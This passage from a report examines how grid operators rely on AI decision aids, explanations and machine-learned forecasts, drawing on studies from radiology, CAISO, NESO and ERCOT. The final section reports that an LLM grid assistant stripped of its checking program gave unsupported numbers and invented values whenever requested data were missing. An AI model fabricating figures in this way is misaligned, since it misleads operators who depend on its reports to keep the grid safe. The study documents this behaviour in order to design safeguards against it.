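Students therefore followed a wrong aid in one simulator but abandoned a useful one in the chemical plant simulator, possibly because they had familiar procedures to use there instead. Grid operators also have approved procedures, so they may behave more like the students at the chemical plant. But some of those students turned to the aid only when they had too little time for the procedures. If operators do the same, they will rely on an aid mostly when they have little time to check its advice.

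### What carries over to grid operators

Professional experience doesn't remove the problem, although grid operators know their work far better than these students did. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a medical review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

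| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions much better than the others, but even they were right less than half the time. Pilots made similar errors in a study by Sarter and Schroeder, described by Manzey and colleagues, of decision aids for dealing with ice on the aircraft. When the aids were wrong, the pilots did worse than they had without any aid, even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted the advice. The effect was stronger when the aid recommended an action as well as identifying the problem.

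Grid operators have a better way to check a switching plan than either group had. A radiologist has to judge the image again, but an operator can run a study to see whether the plan would overload a line. A line loaded to 107% of its rating is harder to overlook than a contradiction between several readings. This probably makes errors of commission less likely, if the operator runs the study and its grid model is correct. It helps less with errors of omission, because the operator needs a reason to run a study.

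An operator may also be tempted to skip the check. In the first life-support experiment, checking some faults required students to try a control action. Students with the most automated aid usually opened the readings but often left out the action. Running a study likewise takes more effort than looking at a screen, so an operator might skip it after many successful plans.

The students' readings always clearly contradicted the wrong diagnosis, an advantage that operators often lack. Advice about congestion can be wrong in less obvious ways, such as being slightly too optimistic about a forecast. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), an experiment on urgent medical decisions, included this kind of error. Each participant received nine correct recommendations and three wrong ones, and the researchers placed the wrong ones in borderline cases to make them realistic. A similar grid experiment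 would be a harder and probably fairer test than the life-support simulator.

None of these experiments tested established control-room teams, where colleagues can catch errors that one person misses. In 2003, other control rooms noticed the trouble and kept ringing FirstEnergy, which eventually helped its operators realise that something was wrong. This took time because the operators who answered didn't combine what they had heard.

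Time may matter more than any of these differences. At 15:35 on the day of the blackout, AEP saw that the third line was overloaded. It asked PJM, a neighbouring grid coordinator, to arrange 350 MW of relief by cutting power trades. Such requests were usually for 25 to 50 MW, so staff tried to find out why AEP needed so much, and they were still discussing it when the line tripped about six minutes later. Investigators found that the trade cuts would hardly have reduced the overload, so staff were right to question the request. Only cutting off customers around Cleveland would have relieved the line enough, and nobody had time to work that out.

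## Do explanations help operators reject wrong advice?

Many of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis in the life-support simulator had opened the readings that contradicted it. Designers hope explanations will prevent such errors, because someone who sees the reason for a recommendation may notice that the reason is bad. But giving a reason may also make any recommendation more convincing, including a wrong one.

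In experiments, explanations often lead people to accept correct advice more often, but help them reject wrong advice only in some tasks. The most detailed recent experiments tested students and members of the public, not control-room professionals.

### When checking is cheaper than solving

An explanation can help only if the operator can check it with less effort than solving the problem herself. Suppose a tool recommends opening a coupler because a certain line is out of service. She can confirm the outage on the network map in seconds, whereas finding her own plan might take ten minutes. If the tool's reason is instead that the plan best balances cost and risk, she can confirm that only by working out the alternatives. She may then ignore the tool or accept its plan unchecked.

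The explanation must also look different when the advice is wrong. If software gives an equally plausible reason for every recommendation, operators can't tell from the reasons which recommendations are wrong.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which people's reliance depended more on whether they could verify a claim themselves than on whether they received an explanation.

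### Early experiments and committing first

In the large study mentioned earlier, Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept even incorrect recommendations. Mishra and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which AI advice improved people's decisions, but adding explanations did not improve them further. In another analysis, of 106 experiments, people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

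Also in 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested cognitive forcing, in which the interface makes people think before they accept advice. For example, people may have to make their own decision before they see the tool's. Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance but required more effort.

Committing first would suit an operator planning for the next day, who has time to devise her own plan. In an emergency, it would remove much of the benefit of a fast tool, but she could commit to something smaller, such as which substation she would change or what she thinks is causing the overload.

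Researchers can also record the first decision to check whether someone abandoned a correct judgement because the tool disagreed. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of people monitoring drones for cyberattacks, logs participants' decisions before and after they see the advice.

### Explanations for used-car prices

Mishra and colleagues asked 240 members of the public whether the prices of used cars were reasonable. Each person judged 16 cars with advice from a language model that was right 75% of the time. Some saw only the model's overall verdict. Others also saw written explanations, or separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical details, or both.

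| What people saw | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 67.8% | 43.8% | 61.8% |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 72.1% | 36.4% | 63.1% |
| Overall verdict with explanation | 71.9% | 40.0% | 63.9% |
| All verdicts with explanations | 77.4% | 35.4% | 66.9% |

Explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6% across both kinds of display. Rejection of wrong advice went from 40.0% to 37.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. People with explanations made more correct decisions because they accepted more advice, and most of the advice was right. Someone who accepted everything would have scored 75%, better than any of the four groups.

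People accepted about seven more correct recommendations and two more wrong ones for every 100 they received with the fullest display than with the plainest. The fullest display therefore did more good than harm unless accepting wrong advice was more than about 3.6 times as harmful as rejecting correct advice, which could be true for a switching plan.

The separate verdicts were meant to help people spot doubtful cases. But people accepted more advice when the two verdicts agreed, and when the verdicts conflicted, they decided much as they would have without seeing them. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the overall advice was equally accurate whether the verdicts agreed or conflicted, so agreement did not make the advice more likely to be right. In practice, agreement is often a sign that advice is right, but it can mislead an operator when two tools share an input. A forecast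 and a GridOptions plan may agree simply because GridOptions used that forecast.

These participants also had no easy way to check an explanation. To decide whether a car's condition justified its price, they had to value the car themselves.

### A task with errors that people could find

Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, used a task that was easier to check. For each mission, 142 students had up to 60 seconds to choose the better of two uncrewed vehicles, based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle. Each student completed 60 missions with recommendations and 60 without. The recommendations were wrong 17.5% of the time because the software had missed or miscalculated something, such as the effect of traffic.

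One group saw no extra information. A second saw the software's final score for each vehicle on each criterion, and a third also saw how it had calculated the scores. If the software had overlooked traffic, the traffic symbol was on the map but missing from the third group's graph, so a student could find the error by comparing the two.

Students who received extra information with the recommendations chose correctly 91% of the time, significantly more often than those who received recommendations without it. Accepting every recommendation would have been correct 82.5% of the time, so they must have rejected nearly half the wrong ones, and more if they also rejected some correct ones. Showing the calculation didn't significantly improve accuracy over showing only the scores, but it cut the time for a correct decision from 19.9 to 15.7 seconds. More information can therefore save time if people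 can check it at a glance.

Without a recommendation, students were slightly better at judging whether the extra information was accurate (94% compared with 93%). They may have examined it more closely when they had to make the choice themselves. But the extra information didn't significantly improve their choices when they had no recommendation, so removing the recommendation also had a drawback.

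These students had trained for the task and learned after every mission whether they had been right. Grid operators rarely get such clear feedback, and their tools' errors may be harder to see.

Other research on transparency has also had mixed results. The systematic review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* describes an experiment in which greater transparency helped people both accept correct proposals and reject wrong ones. But Gegoff and colleagues cite experiments in which transparency made people more inclined to agree with the software, and in some of these they rejected less of its wrong advice. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, participants had to identify a hostile ship. An automated aid reduced their steps from about 20 to 16, but making the aid more transparent changed neither the number of steps nor participants'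 accuracy.

### Evidence instead of a recommendation

If a tool's recommendation discourages people from examining the evidence, the tool could omit the recommendation. The computer scientist Tim Miller proposes this approach, which he calls evaluative AI, in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). The tool he describes rules out unlikely options or suggests new ones, then gives evidence for and against whichever option the user wants to examine.

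A grid operator might think, for instance, that a forecast overload will clear by itself when the wind drops. The tool could show her that the latest forecast predicts a drop at 15:00, but that the previous two predicted similar drops too early. She would still have to decide whether to wait.

Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe GridOptions as an application of Miller's evaluative AI. It applies only part of his idea, since operators can compare the plans the software has found but can't use it to assess their own.

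Researchers have compared evaluative AI with ordinary recommendations, but not in studies of grid operators. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reports two experiments in which evaluative AI improved accuracy and reduced over-reliance compared with recommendations and explanations, but slightly increased under-reliance. The tool used weight of evidence, which is the logarithm of the ratio between an observation's probability if a hypothesis is true and its probability if the hypothesis is false. In base 2, an observation four times as likely if the hypothesis is true has a weight of +2, and one a quarter as likely has a weight of −2.

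*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no significant improvement. Its tool showed evidence only on request, and people made little use of it. An operator short of time might not ask for it either.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people word puzzles in which they had to decide whether a set of 16 words contained a certain theme, with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between groups given different kinds of help, but those who explored evidence without a recommendation averaged 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who got only a recommendation.

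The groups also differed in how much evidence they needed before saying that the theme was present. Benk and Miller measured this with signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two kinds of case apart from the willingness to say yes:

**Sensitivity: *d′* = Z(*H*) − Z(*F*)**

**Threshold: *c* = −½ [Z(*H*) + Z(*F*)]**

*H* is the share of real themes that people accept, *F* is the share of false themes they accept, and Z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. Suppose one person accepts 80% of real themes and 20% of false ones, and another accepts 90% and 34%. Both have a sensitivity of about 1.7, so the second person is no better at telling real themes from false ones, but their thresholds are 0 and −0.43, which means the second person accepts themes more readily.

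People who got an AI recommendation had a threshold 0.19 lower than people who had no AI. Adding an explanation and uncertainty information made it 0.34 lower. People who had only the evidence didn't differ significantly from those without AI. Participants who knew more about the task had better sensitivity, but their knowledge didn't prevent the lower threshold.

If the same happened when operators judged whether plans were safe, they would approve more unsafe plans. The experiment doesn't show that this would happen with operators, and its knowledgeable participants were members of the public who were good at word puzzles.

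### The Supportive AI framework

In *The supportive AI framework*, AI4REALNET researchers Wäfler, Hamouche and Eisenegger (2025) object to recommendations more broadly, arguing that people can't properly judge advice based on far more data and factors than they can consider. They want AI to support the operator's own thinking, learning and motivation as well.

The framework has four modes of support. Hamouche, Dettling and colleagues (2026), in *A Methodical Approach to AI-Supported Human Learning in Complex Task Environments*, give examples for network control:

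- **Transparency:** The software marks emerging bottlenecks or shows how disruptions are connected.
- **Exploration:** The operator compares two decisions in a simulated network, or asks for evidence about her own assumption.
- **Animation:** The software prompts her to reflect, for example by asking which indicators led her to expect a certain outcome.
- **Mirroring:** The software shows her, for example, that her forecasts are regularly too optimistic.

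Some of these could help an operator reject wrong advice. If she regularly compares her predictions with what happened, she may learn which situations she misjudges. But a question that helps her learn when the grid is calm could dangerously distract her during an overload.

The framework comes from theories of decision-making, learning and motivation, and its developers have not yet shown that it works better than ordinary recommendations. Hamouche and colleagues write that AI4REALNET still aims for proof of concept in evaluation studies. *Augmented Cognition Requires a Psychologically Sound Human Role* (Zinsli, Kalt and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the framework's design method with an invented heating and ventilation company.

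Zinsli and colleagues argue that people are not suited to evaluating AI recommendations at all, and that errors become harder to recognise as AI improves. This is too sweeping for switching plans, because an operator can simulate a plan's effect on line loadings without understanding how the tool found it. The argument is stronger for stability predictions, which operators can't check quickly, and for the claim that a plan is the best available.

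### What other measures would cost in time

Telling operators about a tool's known errors takes little time. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) studied people choosing job applicants with an AI system. Those told about possible system errors checked its recommendations more thoroughly, and people who checked more tended to choose more suitable applicants. Reminding people of their responsibility for the decision didn't have the same effect.

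General warnings have limits, because the life-support students knew that their aid was imperfect and many still followed its wrong diagnosis. A specific warning, such as one that a tool ignores the voltage difference across a coupler, should be more useful. It would take the operator only seconds if the software displayed it just for the plans affected by that omission.

Less aggregated data takes longer to read, and the evidence for showing it is weaker. Kupfer and colleagues recommend it, but in the car-price experiment, separate verdicts reduced rejection of wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%. Those verdicts were further AI judgements rather than raw data. A grid operator would probably find the loading of each line more useful than separate scores for safety and cost, because she can compare loadings with measurements.

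An operator can read a confidence rating almost instantly, but it may not help. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* describes an experiment in which an aid indicated whether it was somewhat or highly confident. Greater transparency helped people tell right advice from wrong, but the confidence ratings did not improve their use of the aid. On a grid, a tool could also give a high confidence rating to a plan based on an outdated switch position.

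An independent simulation would test the advice most directly. Mussi and colleagues note that operators already verify their own solutions this way. If a simulation takes two minutes, an operator with 15 minutes left has time to run it, but one with three minutes may not. A control room could require the simulation whenever time allows and approve some standard plans in advance for emergencies. The simulation must use fresh measurements so that it doesn't repeat the tool's errors.

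### An experiment for grid operators

*Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026), a paper on explanations for energy grids, assumes that a well-written but wrong explanation would mislead an operator, but says it didn't test this. It suggests a study in which about ten participants would try to identify corrupted explanations. That could show whether people notice the errors, but comparing explanations and measuring reliance would require a larger experiment.

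Such an experiment could recruit 24 working operators from several transmission companies and give each of them 36 congestion problems in a simulator. They would see a third of the recommendations without an explanation, a third with the share each input contributed, and a third with a table of line loadings and rejected alternatives. For each display, operators would have four minutes for half the problems and 12 minutes for the rest, so each operator would need up to about five hours over several sessions. Two of the six recommendations in each combination of display and time limit would be wrong, which would give 96 decisions about wrong advice for each display. Some errors should be visible in an explanation, such as a wind reading that has stopped updating, and others only in a new study with correct switch positions. The researchers would rotate the problems so that each appeared equally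 often with every display and time limit, and let operators run studies whenever they wanted. They would then compare over-reliance and under-reliance for each display and time limit. If an explanation reduced over-reliance without increasing under-reliance, it would have helped operators recognise wrong advice. If under-reliance rose as well, the explanation might only have made them more suspicious of all advice.

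## How do control rooms use machine-learned forecasts of sun, wind and demand?

Engineers can compare a solar forecast for noon with the estimated output that afternoon, whether or not anyone acted on the forecast. Switching plans are harder to check, because an operator who rejects one may never learn whether it would have worked. Overload forecasts are also harder to check, because operators can prevent the overload.

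Forecasting is probably where operators rely on machine learning most, for two reasons. Operators need some forecast to decide on actions that take time to carry out, so they only have to choose which one to use. Forecasts also arrive all day, and a company can compare two of them for the same hours to see which has smaller errors. Nobody has counted the decisions that depend on machine-learned forecasts, so this judgment is based on their daily use in control rooms.

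Frequent scoring mostly measures how forecasts perform on ordinary days. A forecast can have a small average error and still fail in the two storms a year that matter most. The International Energy Agency's wind energy research programme, IEA Wind (2022), recommends judging forecasts by their value in making decisions.

### From a forecast to a reserve

Operators combine forecasts of sun, wind and demand to predict net demand, which is total demand minus wind and solar output. Power stations, batteries and imports have to supply it, and operators need enough of them ready before they know the exact amount. Each megawatt of shortfall costs *c*ᵤ, and each megawatt of surplus costs *c*ₒ.

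Suppose an operator considers adding one more megawatt. It saves *c*ᵤ if net demand turns out higher than the level she has already prepared for, and wastes *c*ₒ if it doesn't. She should keep adding until the expected saving equals the expected waste, which happens when:

**Chance that net demand stays within the level = *c*ᵤ / (*c*ᵤ + *c*ₒ)**

Statisticians call such a level a quantile, or a percentile if the chance is a percentage. *Decision-making in energy markets under uncertainty* (Bessa, 2022) gives a rule of the same form for how much energy a wind or solar producer should promise in advance.

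If a shortage costs £9 per megawatt and a surplus £1, the best level to plan for is the 90th percentile of forecast net demand, because 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9. In an invented hour, the median forecast is 30,000 MW, so net demand is equally likely to be higher or lower, and the forecast errors follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1,000 MW.

| Capacity ready | Chance of a shortage | Average shortage | Average surplus | Average cost |
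|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 MW (median) | 50% | 399 MW | 399 MW | £3,990 |
| 30,674 MW (75th percentile) | 25% | 149 MW | 824 MW | £2,170 |
| 31,282 MW (90th percentile) | 10% | 47 MW | 1,329 MW | £1,750 |
| 31,960 MW (97.5th percentile) | 2.5% | 9 MW | 1,969 MW | £2,050 |

An operator may trust the median forecast completely and still add 1,282 MW to it, because a shortage is worse than a surplus. Adding nothing would cost more than twice as much on average.

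By the usual measure of accuracy, the operator's figure would look worse than the forecast. If net demand turns out to be 30,400 MW, the median forecast missed by 400 MW and her figure by 882 MW. But relying on the median would have cost £3,600, while her surplus cost £882. Researchers who want to know whether operators improve a forecast should score their adjustments by cost.

An operator who distrusts the forecast might hold a margin much larger than the costs justify, but she may also hold one because she misunderstood the display. If her screen already shows the 90th percentile without labeling it and she adds another 1,282 MW, she prepares for 99.5% of cases. The rule also assumes that every missing megawatt costs the same, but a large shortage may force the company to cut off customers, which is a good reason to hold a bigger margin than the rule suggests.

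### What Californian operators add by hand

CAISO, which runs most of California's grid, publishes how much its operators change the demand forecast. Its software schedules generation in a series of calculations, including one every 15 minutes and another every five. Operators can raise or lower the forecast. According to CAISO's *2025 Annual Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2026), they added an average of about 1,400 MW between 18:00 and 19:00 in the 15-minute calculation, but about 430 MW in the five-minute one. The evening additions were about 400 MW smaller than the largest averages of the two previous years. In the morning, the largest average addition rose from about 70 MW in 2024 to 770 MW in 2025.

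CAISO says these adjustments correct for inaccuracies in the model and create spare capacity that can raise its output quickly. The evening figures fit the second purpose well, because operators add less in the five-minute calculation, when there is less time for surprises. If they only thought the demand forecast was 1,400 MW too low, they would probably make a similar correction there. However, the same pattern could appear if the earlier forecasts were worse, and the averages can't separate the two explanations.

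Habits and procedures also affect how much operators adjust forecasts. CAISO's operators adjust the 15-minute forecast far more than operators elsewhere in the western United States do. CAISO's *Market Performance and Planning Forum* (2026) credits better processes with reducing its use of adjustments, so smaller additions to the forecast don't necessarily mean that operators trust it more.

CAISO also adds a margin to its day-ahead forecast of net demand, and the size of this margin explicitly depends on uncertainty. Its procedure calls for the 50th percentile of the possible forecast error on moderately uncertain days and a higher percentile on riskier ones. The company's market monitors estimated which percentile it used on each day of 2025. The last column of the table applies the quantile rule in reverse to show how much worse a shortage would have to be than a surplus to justify the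 margin.

| Percentile and hours | Days | Average margin | Margin was enough | Cost ratio that would justify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97.5th, most of the day | 15 | 2,732 MW | 98% of the time | 49 to 1 |
| 75th, most of the day | 41 | 1,558 MW | 89% | 8 to 1 |
| 50th, morning and evening peaks | 48 | 1,538 MW | 81% | 4 to 1 |
| 50th, most of the day | 71 | 1,052 MW | 79% | 4 to 1 |
| No margin | 190 | 0 MW | | |

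The 50th percentile should be enough half the time, but it was enough about 80% of the time, mainly because the software predicts the largest error within each hour rather than a typical one. An operator who took the label literally would think she had an even chance of running short and might add megawatts she didn't need.

The 97.5th percentile has a different weakness, which is that the software has few large errors to learn from. For each hour of the day, it learns from 180 past days, of which only four or five had errors that large. Operators need the estimate most on days like those.

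Some of the largest adjustments of 2025 came on 14 and 15 March, when operators added 2,500 MW or more in the middle of the day. CAISO links these additions to generators departing from their schedules, possibly because of the weather and unusually low solar output. The additions show that operators reacted strongly at the time, but not whether they trusted the forecast less afterwards. Researchers could test that by comparing additions on similar days before and after those two days.

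*Extending Load Forecasting from Zonal Aggregates to Individual Nodes* (2025), a paper on forecasting demand for transmission companies, says that to adjust a forecast confidently or leave it alone, operators need a simple model, figures for how much each input changes the forecast, and an estimate of the uncertainty in the present situation. It concludes that many of the most advanced models are unsuitable because deep neural networks are hard to interpret. *Facilitating AI and System Operator Synergy* (2024) likewise describes explainability as the key to overcoming operators' reluctance to use AI forecasts.

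### An experiment with wind farms in storms

Operators can apply the quantile rule only if they can read a forecast's uncertainty. Corinna Möhrlen, Ricardo Bessa and Nadine Fleischhut tested this with an online game in 2020. Bessa reports 105 participants from the energy industry, but Möhrlen, Giebel and colleagues give 120 in *How do Humans decide under Wind Power Forecast Uncertainty* (2022). The game saved no information about its anonymous players, so it isn't possible to tell how many, if any, were grid operators.

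In each of 12 cases based on real forecasts, participants decided how much of an offshore wind farm's output to sell in advance. Wind turbines shut down when the wind gets too strong, at around 25 metres per second. Selling everything paid well unless that happened:

| | Shutdown | No shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Sell all the output | −5,000 | 5,000 |
| Sell half | 0 | 2,500 |

If *p* is the chance of a shutdown, selling everything earns 5,000 − 10,000*p* on average, and selling half earns 2,500 − 2,500*p*. Selling half earns more when *p* is above one third. At a 40% chance of shutdown, for example, selling half earns 1,500 on average and selling everything earns 1,000. Someone who sees only the most likely outcome, which is no shutdown, would wrongly sell everything.

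IEA Wind's *Insight on Human Decision-making from Probabilistic Forecast Games and Experiments* (2020) describes an experiment in which participants first made decisions using a few single-value forecasts of wind speed and power. They then saw a forecast with uncertainty bands for the same case and could change their decision. They changed 18% of their decisions overall, though in one case 48% of participants changed their minds. With the bands, participants made more correct decisions overall, and 70% of them finished with a result at least as good as before. Bessa describes the gain in income as slight. Afterwards, 93% said they preferred some type of probabilistic forecast, which shows how likely different outcomes are.

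These results are encouraging but weaker than they look. The 70% includes about 10% of participants who never changed a decision, so their results were equal by definition. The other 30% did worse with more information. In one case, the bands showed little uncertainty, which misled participants into expecting no shutdown and wrongly taking the risk.

Möhrlen and colleagues acknowledge that the order of the forecasts causes another problem. People often stick to a decision they have already made, so the experiment may have underestimated how useful the bands would be by themselves, and it can't show how well people would decide with only the bands.

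The researchers designed a second experiment to fix this. Each participant makes 20 decisions with single-value forecasts and 20 with probabilistic ones, in random order, and rates their confidence each time. They learn the outcome after every decision. Some forecasts give false alarms or fail to warn of a shutdown, which lets the researchers study how people react to forecast errors. Bessa said the experiment was still in progress in September 2022.

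In both games, players sell power rather than run a grid. Möhrlen and colleagues argue that the payoffs suit both jobs, because replacing missing power usually costs more than turning down a surplus. That may be true, but losing points in a game is less serious than having to cut off customers, as an operator might.

### Why the screen often shows one line

Hodge, Bessa and colleagues found in *Towards Improved Understanding of the Applicability of Uncertainty Forecasts* (2017) that the industry still mostly used single-value forecasts. One reason is technical. Möhrlen and colleagues write that control-room software accepts only one value for each quantity and can't calculate with a range of outcomes. If the grid model needs one wind figure for 15:00, someone has to choose it, even if the forecaster has estimated a range.

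ESIG, an association of energy companies and researchers, describes older interviews with 33 transmission companies in which only 25% of the interviewees considered uncertainty information important in the control room. It ranked lowest of the kinds of information they discussed. *Predictions and Decision Making for Resilient Intelligent Sustainable Energy Systems* (2024) says operators can find such information hard to understand, especially under time pressure, and recommends training and better displays.

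A forecast drawn as a single line can hide a risk that the operator needs to plan for. Suppose a storm is approaching a wind farm, which has a 70% chance of producing 400 MW and a 30% chance of shutting down completely. The line could show the average, 280 MW, which will not occur in either case, or the most likely value, 400 MW, which leaves out the possible shutdown. An operator needs to see both outcomes to decide whether to keep 400 MW of replacement power ready.

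If net demand has a 90% chance of staying below the upper edge of the forecast band in each hour, it has a smaller chance of staying below it all evening. Over six hours with independent errors, that chance would be only 53% (0.9 to the power of 6). Real errors tend to persist from one hour to the next, so the true figure would be higher, but an operator can't read it from the band. To judge whether a battery will last the evening, she needs forecasts that treat the evening as a whole.

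Bessa warns that a wide uncertainty band can lead to expensive precautions, while a narrow one can make people overconfident. He also describes software that predicts how uncertain the next forecasts will be. An operator who expects congestion in 30 hours could use it to decide whether to reserve a remedy now or, if the remedy would still be available later, wait for a less uncertain forecast.

*Wind energy forecasting challenges for its operational management* recommends that forecasters calculate probabilities even if they pass on only one number. That number can then be a percentile chosen to suit the costs of the decision. The screen should show which percentile it is, or operators may add their own safety margin to the one the software has already included.

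### Solar forecasts in Britain's control room

Britain has about a million solar power systems. When clouds cover many of them at once, net demand rises quickly. NESO, the British system operator, began developing a short-term solar forecast in 2021 with Open Climate Fix, a non-profit. The first operational version entered the control room in December 2022, according to NESO's *Innovation in Action*.

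The tool, called Quartz Solar, combines satellite images and weather forecasts with recent solar output. A neural network covers the first six hours. Another kind of model gradually takes over and extends the forecast to 36 hours. NESO's *Solar PV Nowcasting* (2026), the project's final report, gives several measures of the improvement:

| Comparison | Other forecast | New forecast |
|---|---|---|
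| Average error of NESO's 2021 model and of the project's first models | 650 MW | 233 MW |
| The same, after further development | 650 MW | 190 MW |
| Days with an error of 1,000 MW, NESO's own forecast and Quartz | 23% | 5% |

Open Climate Fix's *National Energy System Operator adopts AI solar forecasting to save £30m* (2025) describes its Quartz tool as 2.8 times more accurate than earlier methods. That figure comes from the first row of the table and applies to forecasts up to two hours ahead. Quartz was still much more accurate than two other forecasts in use later in the project. Its errors were 38% and 39% lower, which makes it about 1.6 times as accurate.

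The drop in large errors may matter more to operators than the average does. If the percentages hold all year, errors of 1,000 MW would occur on about 18 days instead of 84, a difference operators would probably notice without seeing any statistics.

NESO reports that one of the large screens in the control room showed the forecasts for more than two years and that engineers consulted them daily. This is strong evidence that engineers used the forecasts, but it does not show how much they relied on them. An engineer might look at one of these forecasts and then follow a different one, and NESO does not report how many decisions changed because of them.

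These engineers used a neural network even though they couldn't follow its calculations, which suggests that deep learning can be suitable for forecasts that operators have to judge. If a model's errors have stayed small over a long period, operators can partly rely on that record instead of understanding the model, because they can see when the forecast usually goes wrong. The record helps less in weather that is rare in both the operators' experience and the model's data.

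NESO scores its solar forecasts against estimates from a service called PVLive, whose national figure doesn't equal the sum of its regional ones. An operator who sees a miss of 50 MW therefore can't be sure how much of it is forecasting error. It is much harder to attribute a miss of 1,000 MW to errors in the estimates.

Quartz now gives probabilistic forecasts on the control-room display. NESO has also tested them in software that sets the reserve, the spare capacity it keeps ready for errors and failures. In tests on past data, the better forecasts reduced the reserve by up to 96 MW in each half-hour period. The software converts percentiles into megawatts for the operators, but they have to trust that it has chosen a suitable percentile, since a smaller reserve leaves less capacity to cover a bad forecast.

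NESO puts the resulting savings at up to £30 million a year, while Open Climate Fix puts them at at least £30 million. Both figures are estimates, and neither measures how much operators trust the tool.

The forecast service was available more than 99.5% of the time, which could mean up to 44 hours a year without it. A forecast that stopped updating but stayed on the screen would be more dangerous than a missing one. FirstEnergy's operators had a similar problem in 2003, when their alarms failed without their knowing.

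NESO is planning its forecasting for 2030 and beyond. It opened a draft of its *Energy Forecasting Strategy* (2025) to consultation until 19 December 2025, with a delivery plan due in February 2026. According to NESO's notes from a consultation, participants asked for independent annual benchmarks and for evidence that its forecasts match the best commercial and academic ones. Such comparisons would give operators better grounds for trusting a forecast than its developer's own figures.

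### Forecasting customers who can switch off in Texas

In Texas, forecasters also have to predict large flexible loads, which are big customers, such as bitcoin mines, that can reduce their consumption quickly. ERCOT runs most of the state's grid, where demand has reached a record 85,508 MW. *The Essential Role for Explainable AI (XAI) in AI/ML*, a presentation by two ERCOT staff (Tirupati and Fu, 2025), lists forecasts of these loads and of how much energy batteries hold among the AI systems ERCOT had in operation in February 2025.

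Unlike cloud cover, these customers' electricity use changes with prices. Tirupati and Fu propose that explanations show how the forecast depends on the weather, the time of day, the day of the week, electricity prices, and stress on the grid. Post-hoc attribution could show how much each factor contributed to the forecast.

A forecast might show flexible demand falling from 3,000 MW to 1,800 MW at 17:00. If the explanation shows that the fall depends mainly on an expected price rise, the operator can monitor the price. If it stays low, she has a specific reason to prepare for up to 1,200 MW more demand than forecast. An explanation based only on the time of day would give her much less to check.

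According to the presentation, explanations should improve both forecast accuracy and grid reliability, but it reports no accuracy figures and no tests with operators. Explanations could help engineers find a missing input and build a better model, but they don't by themselves make an existing forecast more accurate. It is also unclear whether operators would adjust forecasts better after reading explanations, because experiments with explanations have had mixed results.

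Tirupati and Fu also require ERCOT's forecasts and other applications to be reproducible and traceable, because ERCOT has to comply with regulations and may face legal disputes. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026) quotes an expert who believes that most utilities couldn't reconstruct what an AI system had read or why it acted as it did.

Good records would help operators as well as lawyers. If ERCOT stored each forecast with its inputs and the operator's adjustment, engineers could tell after a bad evening whether the model had failed, a price feed had stopped, or the operator's adjustment had been too small. Without those records, operators might lose trust in a forecast that had been right.

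## Does an assistant that answers in plain language change the problem?

An operator who doubts a forecast usually has to look for the reason in other systems. Several groups are building assistants that would let her type the question instead. These assistants use language models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. They can find a procedure, summarise alarms or outage requests, run simulations in other software and describe the results in sentences.

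Operators can more easily ask a plain-language assistant for evidence, but a well-written answer may also make them think they don't need any. Staff at CAISO in California already use such an assistant to review outages. Published results on these assistants cover speed and software errors, but not whether operators notice a wrong answer.

### From a question to a simulated answer

Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, describe a prototype for the Greek transmission grid. It works with a digital twin, a computer model of the grid that uses measurements from the real one. Suppose an operator asks which line had the highest loading at 18:00 and whether anything was outside its limits. The prototype answers in six steps:

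1. The language model picks one of nine permitted tools, here a power-flow simulation, and fills in the date and hour.
2. A separate checking program confirms that the tool is on the list and the inputs are valid.
3. The simulator calculates line loadings and voltages for that hour.
4. Ordinary software reduces the results to a few labelled facts. F1 might be the highest line loading.
5. The language model writes an answer that contains the labels, and the checking program replaces them with the numbers. If the model writes a number itself, the program discards the text and shows a standard summary.
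6. The operator sees the answer, then a list of the numbers with their units and times, and the tool and inputs that produced them.

If she asks what would happen after the loss of a line, she must approve the simulation before it runs.

To find out what each part contributes, Mylonas and colleagues also ran the assistant without the checking program, and with simple rules in place of the language model.

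| | Full assistant | No checking program | Rules instead of a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right tool and inputs (186 ordinary requests) | 97% | 95% | 77% |
| Ordinary requests completed correctly | 92% | 47% | 77% |
| Answers in which the data supported every number | 100% | 39% | 100% |

Without the checks, the model still chose the right tool nearly every time, but gave numbers that the data didn't support. When the requested data were missing, it made up values in all 30 runs. The comparison exaggerates the effect of the checks, because the version without them also had to read long raw results instead of short summaries. The simple rules never invented a number, but couldn't handle requests that needed two tools.

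The full assistant made a less obvious kind of error. In the main test, it chose the wrong tool or inputs for 11 of 310 ordinary requests, or about 3.5%. Five times it fetched a similar dataset, such as forecast generation instead of forecast demand, and five times it used the wrong day or hour. The numbers were real, but they weren't the ones requested. An operator who asked for the loading at 18:00 might get the figure for 17:00, correctly labelled as 17:00, and would catch the error only if she read the label.

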